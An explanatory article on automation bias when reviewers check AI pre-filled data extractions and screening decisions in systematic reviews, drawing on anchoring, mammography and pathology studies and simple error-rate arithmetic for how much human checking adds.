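# Automation bias when people check machine-filled data extractions and screening decisions

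## What a reviewer is asked to do when a machine has filled in the form

In a systematic review, researchers choose a question, such as whether supervised exercise relieves chronic back pain, search for all the relevant studies, and combine the findings using methods set out in advance. Doctors and the panels that write treatment guidelines rely on these reviews because a single study is often too small to settle a question. *Development, testing and use of data extraction forms in systematic reviews* (Büchter, Weise and Pieper, 2020) divides the work into five steps: formulating the question, searching for studies, assessing the studies and extracting their data, synthesising the data, and interpreting the findings. Much of the work is sorting relevant studies from irrelevant ones and copying data out of those that remain. Software can now attempt both tasks first, leaving a person to check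 its answers.

### Screening and data extraction

Reviewers search broadly because a missed study can change the result. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource for training* reports that searches returning more than ten thousand publications are not uncommon, and that on average only about 3% of the results are relevant. Reviewers then screen the results to decide which studies enter the review, labelling each record include or exclude, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. If they wrongly keep an abstract, they will see the study again at the full-text stage, but they usually won't see a wrongly excluded one again.

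Reviewers then extract data by filling in a form for each included study with the details that the review needs. Cochrane, an international organisation, produces health reviews and sets standards for them. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of its handbook, counts any information about a study as data, from its funding to its results. The figures used in the statistics are only a small part of this. For an outcome on a scale, such as a pain score, reviewers look for each group's number of participants, mean and standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean).

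Consider an invented trial. Its investigators assign 120 adults with chronic back pain at random, 60 to supervised exercise and 60 to usual care, and record pain on a scale from 0 to 100 at 12 weeks and again at six months. Some people drop out, so the 12-week analysis covers 54 people in the exercise group and 56 in usual care. The results table has "38.2 (2.9)" for exercise and "46.0 (2.8)" for usual care, with a footnote explaining that the brackets hold standard errors. The review's protocol specifies pain at 12 weeks. For the exercise group, a short extraction form should look like this:

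| Field | In the trial report | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 60 randomised, 54 analysed | 54 |
| Mean pain score | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Standard deviation | Absent; standard error of 2.9 | 21.3 |
| Follow-up time | 12 weeks and six months | 12 weeks |

Even this small form takes some judgment. Li and colleagues warn that trial reports often contain several results for the same outcome, that the sample size behind a result is not always obvious, and that reviewers often have to calculate the standard deviation from another statistic. Here they would use the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. The standard deviation is therefore 2.9 × √54, or about 21.3.

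Writing 2.9 in that box is an easy mistake, and it can distort the meta-analysis, the calculation that pools the trials. A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise results. If a reviewer makes the mistake for both groups, the variance of this trial's result shrinks about 55-fold, and in the simplest kind of meta-analysis the trial's weight grows by the same factor. The difference between the groups stays at 7.8 points in favour of exercise. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, should run from 15.7 points in favour of exercise to 0.1 points against it. With the wrong entries it runs from 8.9 to 6.7 points in favour, so an uncertain benefit looks well established.

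### Safeguards against human error

People made data extraction errors long before machines did. Li and colleagues note that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect these errors, so a review team has to catch its own.

In independent dual extraction, two people extract the same data without seeing each other's answers, then settle the differences. In verification, a less demanding safeguard, one person produces the answers and another checks them against the source. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner 2025) brings together earlier studies that found error rates of 14 to 16% with independent dual extraction and 16 to 24% with verification, against 34 to 36% for one person working alone.

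Cochrane's conduct standards, the Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews (MECIR), are stricter for outcome data than for study characteristics, such as a trial's setting. Under Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, at least two people must extract outcome data independently, and the team must define in advance how it will resolve disagreements. For study characteristics, the same procedure is highly desirable but not mandatory. Cochrane's reason is that outcome data feed directly into the synthesis and so into the review's conclusions.

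Two further MECIR rules apply to the back pain trial. Teams must use a form they have piloted, and they must compare the size and direction of effects in the finished review with those in the original reports. That comparison might well catch the error in the standard deviation, because the interval in the review would be far narrower than the one in the trial report. It could easily miss a six-month mean entered in the 12-week field if both results point the same way.

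Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires two people to judge independently whether each study meets the eligibility criteria, normally from the full text. Two independent screeners are desirable but not mandatory for the initial screening of titles and abstracts, so one person may make the first and largest round of exclusions.

Guidance elsewhere is less uniform. Büchter and colleagues compared 25 handbooks, textbooks and articles. Seventeen recommended that at least two people take part in extraction, and 11 recommended that they work independently and in parallel. One recommended that a second person double-check the first person's entries.

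When two reviewers extract data independently, comparing their forms can reveal errors that neither suspected. If one writes 2.9 and the other 21.3, the mismatch is easy to see. Li and colleagues report that most disagreements are plain errors by one extractor, which a short discussion resolves. Occasionally a third person has to arbitrate, or the team writes to the investigators. The method fails when both reviewers make the same mistake, which is more likely when a table is confusing.

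### Where the machine enters

Automation in reviews was modest until recently. In *A question of trust*, O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues (2019) described reviewers as slow to adopt it. In the most common machine-assisted approach to screening at that time, software learned from a batch of human decisions and sorted the remaining records from most to least likely to be relevant, but a person still decided on every one. For extraction, most tools highlighted sentences that might contain an answer and did not enter anything in the form, according to the Cochrane handbook's passage on automation, also from 2019. In that passage, Li and colleagues suggested that such tools might first be used to check manual extraction.

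Current products tend to reverse those roles. Covidence, a web platform for running reviews, sends a study's full text to one of Google's Gemini models and shows reviewers suggested values to accept or reject, some with a supporting quote from the study. The fields Covidence lists include total sample size and the number of withdrawals. As of August 2026, Covidence turns on extraction suggestions by default, so a team may work from a form that a machine has already filled in without having decided to use AI.

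Nested Knowledge can extract quantitative data for meta-analysis and suggest tags that a reviewer can accept or ignore. DistillerSR advertises software that completes and submits entire extraction forms automatically.

In screening, the software may rank records or label them outright. Review Copilot, the program that *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* evaluated, labels abstracts and full texts as inclusions or exclusions. A ranking is a weaker hint, but a reviewer who sees a record near the bottom of the list knows roughly how the software rated it. Some teams also set a stopping rule, such as a certain number of exclusions in a row, after which nobody reads the remaining records.

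Nobody has a good figure for how many reviews now use these tools. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, searched for health reviews that reported using AI and found 111 published up to September 2025. About nine in ten dated from 2020 or later, and 38 came from the first part of 2025. The 111 reviews included 134 uses of AI, 88 of them in title and abstract screening and 21 in data extraction. The most common tool was ASReview, a ranking program used in 24 reviews. For extraction, human reviewers supplemented or verified the tools' output.

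These counts come without a total number of reviews for comparison, and they are probably too low. Abogunrin and colleagues left out reviews that mentioned a platform such as Covidence without confirming use of its AI features. Jay, in a 2026 protocol for a study of AI in systematic reviews, describes disclosure of AI use as inconsistent.

Methods research has grown faster. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 evaluations published from 2021 to early 2025, of which 61.7% dealt with title and abstract screening and 26.1% with extraction. Most measured technical performance, such as the share of relevant records a tool found. Few tested a tool during a real review, where a person would be checking its output. Cochrane has begun a study of that kind. In 2026 it announced that it had chosen two tools, Laser AI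 and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions to try out with its author teams.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Suppose a tool reads the back pain trial and fills in the form with 54, 38.2, 2.9 and 12 weeks. Every entry is right except the standard deviation, 2.9. Beside that entry, the tool displays a supporting quote, "38.2 (2.9)", copied accurately from the results table but without the footnote.

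A person starting from an empty form has to find the table, work out what kind of number the 2.9 in brackets is, and convert it before writing anything down. The checker, the person who confirms, changes or rejects the machine's answers, can finish the same field by finding 2.9 in the table and clicking accept. That feels like checking, and it would have been enough for the mean, but for the standard deviation it confirms only that the number appears in the paper.

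Some answers do not appear in the paper. Gartlehner gives an example in which a language model reported 17 women (40.5%) in the placebo group of a drug trial. The investigators had published the group's size and its percentage of men, and the model had calculated the figures for women by subtraction. To verify that entry, a checker has to notice that it was calculated and redo the calculation, which is close to the work the tool was supposed to save.

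The larger change is in how errors are found. When two people extract data independently and one makes a mistake, their answers differ, which prompts a second look. Someone checking a pre-filled form gets no such prompt, and will find the error only if they doubt an answer that looks finished. Checking a colleague's extraction always had this weakness, but software extends it to fields that two people would previously have extracted separately.

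Adding a second person does not automatically fix this. *From review to synthesis*, a methods guide from 2026, describes one reviewer extracting data with an AI tool and a second cross-checking the result. Both people's work then depends on the same machine answer. Even if two reviewers open separate copies of the same pre-filled form and never confer, their agreement on 2.9 is weak evidence that 2.9 is right, because the tool may have influenced both of them. As worded, the MECIR rule for outcome data requires two people to each extract the data, so one person approving a machine's entries does not meet it.

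### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

A checker can leave 2.9 in place for quite different reasons, and psychologists have separate names for them.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. For example, a checker reads a results table's footnote about standard errors and doubts the machine's value of 2.9, but keeps it because they assume the tool accounted for the footnote. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on pilots and automated cockpit aids. In simulated flights, pilots sometimes acted on a false automated warning, or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, even though other instruments showed the aircraft's true state.

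Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than the task requires because it usually works. After forty forms without a mistake, the checker approves the forty-first without opening the trial report, and so never sees the footnote, let alone discounts it.

Anchoring is the pull of a value seen first on later judgments, whether or not a machine supplied that value. In the example, suppose the investigators had shown the mean only as a point on a graph. A checker who would have read the point as 42 with an empty form sees 38 already in the box, studies the graph carefully, and settles on 39. The effect might have been the same if a colleague had pencilled in the 38.

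Researchers disagree about whether complacency is separate from automation bias, according to *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. The review describes automation bias as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when contradictory and more accurate information is available, and for simplicity it uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is still useful when designing a review workflow, because the remedies differ. A complacent checker needs a reason to open the source, but that won't help a biased checker who has already opened it. An anchored checker may need to read the graph before seeing the machine's number.

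The finished form doesn't show which of these happened, because it contains the same 2.9 each time. Researchers can measure the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the checker finds and corrects. Few studies have measured it in systematic reviewing, so much of the evidence comes from other work in which people check machines, and it may not apply to reviewing. Review teams also have little data from their own projects. Covidence logs accepted and rejected suggestions internally but gives users no report of them, and even a full log would show only how often reviewers accepted suggestions, without showing how many suggestions were wrong.

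If a review has 1,000 pre-filled entries, 50 of them wrong, and the checker never spoils a correct one, catching 80% of the errors leaves 10 in the data, while catching 20% leaves 40. In either case, the authors could truthfully write that a person had verified every entry.

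## How a suggested answer changes what the checker sees and decides

Someone filling in an empty field has to work out, for example, how many people in the exercise group a result covers. If the field already contains 60, they only have to decide whether 60 is right. This is quicker, but it is also easier to get wrong when the trial report has several plausible numbers.

### One check, step by step

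To check one entry, the checker reads the suggestion, searches the source, decides when to stop searching, and judges whether they have found what the field requires. These four steps are only a way to organise the evidence, nearly all of which comes from other tasks, such as pricing apartments and reading mammograms.

Data extracted from the invented back pain trial could be wrong in several ways. Suppose the trial's report also gives the exercise group's mean pain score at the start (55.1) and at six months (41.6). Every wrong entry below is a number that the checker could find in the report.

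| Field | Wrong entry | Where the checker finds it | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 60 | Abstract and baseline table, for everyone randomised | 54, the people analysed at 12 weeks |
| Mean pain score | 55.1 | Baseline table | 38.2 |
| Mean pain score | 41.6 | Results table, six-month column | 38.2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | Results table, in brackets | 21.3, calculated from the standard error |

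Entering the baseline mean would cause the largest error. If the form has 55.1 for exercise and the correct 46.0 for usual care, a benefit of 7.8 points would appear as a harm of 9.1.

A suggestion can influence the checker before they open the paper. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked students whether quantities such as the height of Mount Everest were higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then asked for an estimate. They set each low anchor so that only 15% of a separate group, who saw no anchors, had guessed below it. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, report that a much larger share of the students who saw the low anchor judged the true value to be below it, so the anchor had shifted their view before they gave an estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed that people treat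 a number put to them as a possible answer, at least briefly.

That possible answer can then affect which information people focus on. Chapman and Johnson had 24 students set rents for apartments described by their distance from campus, appearance and safety. A very attractive or very unattractive apartment appeared next to each one and served as the anchor. The students had to move a cursor over a box to read each feature, so the researchers could time how long they looked. In the neutral condition, students looked longer at features that resembled the anchor. They spent 1.61 seconds on an apartment's best feature when the anchor was attractive and 1.32 seconds when it was unattractive. For the worst feature, the times were 1.29 and 1.48 seconds.

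Other students first had to name the feature on which the two apartments differed most. They looked longer at the differences, and the anchor had no reliable effect on the rents they gave. But the experiment was small and gave only weak evidence that looking longer at the differences changed those rents.

If checkers search in the same way, someone with 60 in mind will notice the 60 in the abstract and pass over the 54 at the head of a results column. Searching the PDF for 60 makes this worse, because the results won't include the 54.

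It is harder to judge when to stop looking with a suggested answer in view, because the checker can stop at the first match. Mammograms offer no such match, but radiologists sometimes read them faster with a machine's help. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the mean time per examination fell from 21 seconds without AI to 13 seconds with it. The readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell by 7%, and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%.

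A shorter search isn't always worse. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast but performed better. Similarly, a checker loses nothing by skipping a paper's introduction if the suggestion leads straight to the correct table. A shorter search becomes a problem when the suggestion leads to the wrong table and the checker looks no further.

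In the last step, the checker judges the match by confirming the treatment group, outcome, time point, set of patients and type of statistic, as well as the digits. The 60 in the baseline table belongs to the right group in the right trial, so most of these details match. Only the set of patients is wrong, and the checker has to remember to check it.

A shift in judgment does not always change a decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers substantially shifted doctors' probability estimates but did not change their treatment choices. Making the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce the effect on the estimates. Abstract screening may be somewhat protected for the same reason, since a reviewer whose impression shifts slightly can still make the same include or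 exclude decision. In data extraction, the answer is the number itself, so any shift changes the recorded data.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman also proposed a way to measure how strongly an anchor pulls. One group answers after seeing a high anchor and another after seeing a low one, and the index compares the gap between their answers with the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

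An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the median answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median answers were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or 0.62.

The original study had 156 students and 15 such quantities, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs it. The researchers used estimates from 53 students who saw no anchors to set the anchors for the other 103. The mean index was 0.49. A larger online experiment, *Fooling with facts* (2019), found a mean of 0.61. Its anchors often came from past values of the quantity and were usually in the same unit, which probably made them seem relevant. Suggestions in a pre-filled form also seem relevant and use the same unit as the answer, and they are usually correct, so people have more reason to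 heed them than the students had.

The index suits extraction best when checkers have to estimate a value, such as one read from a graph. Suppose one group sees a pre-filled value of 38 and gives a median estimate of 39, while another sees 46 and gives a median estimate of 44. The index is (44 − 39) ÷ (46 − 38), or 0.63.

The index works badly for numbers that people copy. Suppose half the checkers see the correct sample size, 54, and half see 60. If 40% of those who see 60 accept it and everyone else enters 54, the median is 54 in both groups, so the index is zero despite the accepted errors.

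### Accuracy lost under wrong suggestions

A more useful measure for copied numbers and yes-or-no decisions is the accuracy that people lose when the suggestion is wrong:

accuracy lost = accuracy unaided − accuracy when the suggestion is wrong

A checker's accuracy with and without the machine's suggestions has to be measured on comparable items. Machines tend to fail on cases that people also find hard, so comparing a checker's unaided accuracy on ordinary entries with their aided accuracy on entries the machine got wrong would exaggerate how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy.

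Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammogram cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 of its false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

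On the false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, a gain of 18 points. That is odd if people simply follow the machine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the AI, although the tool had flagged three areas. Those areas had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured readers. Readers also always read the cases unaided first, so seeing them again could explain some of the change in either direction.

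Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that their gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers interpreted this as reduced search effort. But the difference is small, and fixation rate can't show whether a reader looked at the cancer and dismissed it or never looked at it.

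A better-known mammography experiment produced even starker figures, but they do not measure how much accuracy was lost. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

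| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that put the category too high.

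Dratsch and colleagues reported no unaided readings for comparison, so the gaps in the table combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced readers could have rated only half of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points, not 60. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the readings had no real consequences and that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. Rarer errors might mislead people more often or less often. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice, but its rates shouldn't be applied to data extraction.

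### Tumour cell estimates with and without AI

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. This is more like reading a value from a graph than copying one from a table. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with a working AI system. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

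The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 moved from the correct side to the wrong one in line with an incorrect AI estimate, and 29 moved the other way after a correct one.

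The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 changes divided by all 560 cases. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, and none of those could have produced this kind of error. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgment must therefore be higher than 7%. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Two readings of the same slide often differ, and the experiment had no group that read the images twice unaided.

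Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI's estimates. In the simplest version of this measure, the weight is how far a person moves their estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and finishes at 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the researchers' statistical model, the average weight was 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate.

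These figures probably overstate how much seeing the AI's estimate influences the checker. When the first guess was poor and the AI's estimate was accurate, a fresh unaided reading would also tend to be closer to the AI's estimate, because both reflect what is on the slide. The model can't separate this effect from the influence of seeing the AI's number.

Overturned judgments were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates each. Time pressure did appear to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, though 19 cases on each side is very few. The weight given to the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues concede that a countdown on each image is unlike the usual pressure in pathology, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Reviewers with a stack of papers to extract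 face much the same pressure as those pathologists.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts relied on it more when they felt confident in their AI-assisted answers, so a checker's confidence may be a poor guide to whether they have checked enough.

### From images to text

Radiologists and reviewers both have a machine's answer in view and a source that may contradict it, and both decide how hard to look. Findings from other kinds of work about where people look and when they stop are therefore worth taking seriously in extraction.

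A mammogram can be ambiguous even to an expert who studies it for an hour, whereas most fields in an extraction form have an answer that two careful people would agree on once they had found the right table and footnote. This should make a reviewer's errors easier to correct in extraction. However, a mammogram contains no printed category to compare with the suggestion, while a trial report may print the machine's wrong number in three places, and finding an exact match makes the check seem more reliable than it is.

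The effort of checking also varies. Sánchez hypothesises that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a clinician can inspect a flagged area with little effort, while checking a whole diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In data extraction, confirming the number of people randomised takes seconds, but confirming a calculated standard deviation means redoing the calculation.

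Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases as written reports instead of images. Each case included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and some estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

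This study also had no unaided group, and it had only ten residents at each level of training. Still, putting the evidence into words did not protect people who were unsure how to interpret it. The same may be true of a checker who reads "standard error" in a footnote without knowing that the value needs converting.

The effect may not be limited to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

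### When accepting the machine's answer is reasonable

Accepting the machine's answers is sensible if the machine is more accurate than the person. If a checker working alone would get 85% of entries right and the machine gets 95%, accepting every machine answer would leave 50 errors in 1,000 entries, compared with 150 if the checker ignored the machine. Even a perfect checker would accept 950 of the machine's entries, so a high acceptance rate does not prove bias.

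Checkers can also make the data worse by changing correct entries. If the machine is right 95% of the time, 1,000 entries contain 50 errors. A checker who catches 60% of them removes 30, but if they also spoil 4% of the 950 correct entries, they add 38, leaving 58 errors instead of 50. At this accuracy, checking improves the data only if the percentage of errors fixed is more than 19 times the percentage of correct entries spoiled.

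The same reasoning applies to anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to give independent advice a weight of about 0.5, but that people typically give it only about 0.3. More accurate advice deserves more weight. If the machine's typical error is half the size of the person's, and the two err independently with no tendency to be too high or too low, the best average gives the machine a weight of 0.8, so an expert who gives it 0.44 is relying on it too little.

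Doctors sometimes rely on a machine too little. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which the language model GPT-4, working alone, had a median score of 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely better than the 74% scored by doctors using conventional resources. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little, but the doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

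So the objection shows that frequent acceptance alone does not prove bias. It is a much weaker defence of accepting everything, because an overall accuracy of 95% can hide large differences between fields. Suppose the machine is right on 882 of 900 simple entries but only 68 of 100 standard deviations, which is 950 out of 1,000 overall. If the checker alone would get 85 of the standard deviations right, accepting the machine's answers there leaves 17 more errors than working them out by hand. A sensible checker trusts the machine on the simple fields and opens the paper for the others.

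The checker can also consult the source, whereas someone guessing the length of a river has little to go on besides the anchor. It may be reasonable to accept 2.9 before reading the footnote, but keeping it after reading there that the brackets hold standard errors is automation bias. If accepting every entry really were the best policy, the review team should report that it used the machine's data unchecked, because a person who accepts every entry catches no errors.

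To show bias, researchers must compare how people answer the same fields with and without suggestions. They could establish the correct answers in advance, then randomly give each checker some empty fields, some with a right suggestion and some with a wrong one, rotating them across checkers so that every field appears in all three forms. Every checker would have the paper open. If wrong suggestions did no harm, checkers would answer those fields as accurately as the empty ones.

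Suppose instead that checkers get 85% of the empty fields right, 98% of those with a right suggestion and 40% of those with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions then lower accuracy by 45 percentage points, on fields where the paper contained the answer and most people could find it unaided. Some of that drop could still come from checkers reasonably deciding to save time, so the researchers would also need to record who had opened the relevant page. Checkers who read the decisive footnote and still kept the wrong number would be the clearest cases of bias.

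If the machine is right 95% of the time, these checkers would still finish with 951 correct entries in 1,000. That is far more than the 850 they would get right alone, and one more than the 950 the machine got right before they checked its work.

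## Why checking weakens when machine errors are rare and time is short

Those checkers produced a net gain of only one correct entry because they fixed 20 of the machine's 50 errors but introduced errors into 19 of its 950 correct entries. When the machine is more accurate, checkers have fewer errors to fix and more correct entries to spoil. They may also check less carefully when the machine is rarely wrong, which would reduce the benefit further.

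### What a round of checking adds

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the catch rate, and c the false correction rate, which is the share of correct machine answers that the checker changes to wrong ones. The checker misses a share 1 − d of the machine's errors, so these make up e(1 − d) of all entries. The checker also spoils a share c of the correct entries, which adds (1 − e)c. Together they give the residual error rate, the share of answers still wrong after checking:

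residual error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)c

Without checking, the error rate would be e. If checkers correct a share d of the machine's errors and wrongly change a share c of its correct outputs, checking removes e·d from that rate and adds (1 − e)·c. It therefore lowers the total number of errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·c.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 fields. The inputs are illustrative, with c set at 0.5% for both machines.

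| | Less accurate machine | More accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Machine errors before checking | 100 | 20 |
| Errors fixed | 60 | 4 |
| Machine errors left | 40 | 16 |
| Correct entries spoiled | about 5 | about 5 |
| Total wrong after checking | about 45 | about 21 |

With the more accurate machine, the hours spent checking leave the data very slightly worse than before. The review team should still prefer that machine, because its data contain fewer than half as many errors as the other machine's.

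At a 2% error rate, the checker has to catch about 25% of the errors to break even, and at 1%, about 50%. These thresholds are simplified because they weight all errors equally. Correcting one standard deviation that is far too small could easily matter more to a review than introducing errors into five descriptions of a trial's setting.

### How often current models are wrong

To use the formula, a team needs an estimate of e. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues tested four AI systems on studies of two urine tests for bladder cancer. The systems had to fill in four-cell tables with the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which reviewers use to calculate a test's accuracy. Six papers contained enough information to complete 11 of these tables, and each system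 attempted every table 20 times.

| System | Correct cells out of 880 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 859 | 2.4% |
| MedNuggetizer, a tool for medical documents | 853 | 3.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 834 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 813 | 7.6% |

The benchmark also included five tables that nobody could complete from the papers. The researchers had told the systems to answer "Not derivable" if any cell was uncertain, and the systems invented numbers in only one of 400 attempts at these tables.

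If c is 0.5%, a checker has to catch more than 20% of Claude's errors, or more than 6% of Gemini's, to improve the data. These error rates probably apply only to similar tasks, since the systems were copying or deriving whole numbers on a single topic. A form that asks for standard deviations at a particular time point gives a machine more ways to make errors. But the three general-purpose models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

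The errors were also unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. All 21 of Claude's wrong cells were in two of the 11 tables, and 59 of Gemini's 67 came from a single paper. When a system got one cell wrong, it usually got the rest of that table wrong in the same attempt. A checker might therefore see many correct papers in a row and then one with several errors. Clustering could help, because someone who spots one wrong count will probably recheck the other three, but a checker who has stopped opening the papers by then will miss all four.

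Developers often measure e but assume a value for d. *EviSearch* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from clinical trials, estimates reviewers' effort by assuming that they correct every wrong cell they inspect, so d is 100% for those cells. The developers acknowledge that this gives a bound on the accuracy a team could reach in practice, not a measurement of it.

### Trust learned from a reliable machine

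The most obvious reason to expect d to fall as e falls is that people learn from experience. Romeo and Conti describe reliability as the strongest influence on trust in automation and note that greater accuracy can make people less critical of a system's output.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises earlier research reporting that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. So people do not necessarily trust accurate machines too much, but the trust they build on easy papers may carry over to a difficult one.

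People can also be slow to notice that a machine has got worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes a study in which 48 physicians made diagnoses with an AI system whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only six mentioned the decline unprompted. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed the decline.

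The physicians' average trust in the system did fall, from 3.40 to 3.03, so they may have sensed a problem without identifying it. Half of them had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and their confidence in those unaided answers fell too, although their accuracy did not. An extraction team's tool could decline in a similar way if the team moved from well-reported drug trials to older trials with confusing tables.

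### Rare targets and the low-prevalence effect

Even someone with no opinion of the machine might miss more errors when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people say whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

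*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for targets at a low prevalence of 1 to 30% and at a medium prevalence of 40 to 60%. The results suggest that people missed more targets at low prevalence because they demanded more evidence before reporting one. This demand was 1.8 standard deviations higher than at medium prevalence, while the ability to tell targets from other objects barely changed. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

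When machine errors are rare, a checker can reasonably want more evidence before changing an entry. Suppose that, on a quick look, a checker sees an apparent mismatch in 60% of wrong entries and, by misreading the paper, in 3% of correct ones. If the machine is wrong in 10% of entries, about 69% of the apparent mismatches are real errors. If it is wrong in 2%, only about 29% are. The checker is then right to doubt their own reading, but should reread the table, because accepting the machine's answer without a second look would leave the real errors uncorrected.

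The same caution should reduce false corrections. With the more accurate machine above, if the false correction rate c fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the checker would fix four errors and spoil one correct entry. The earlier example may therefore be too pessimistic, because it lowers the catch rate but keeps c fixed.

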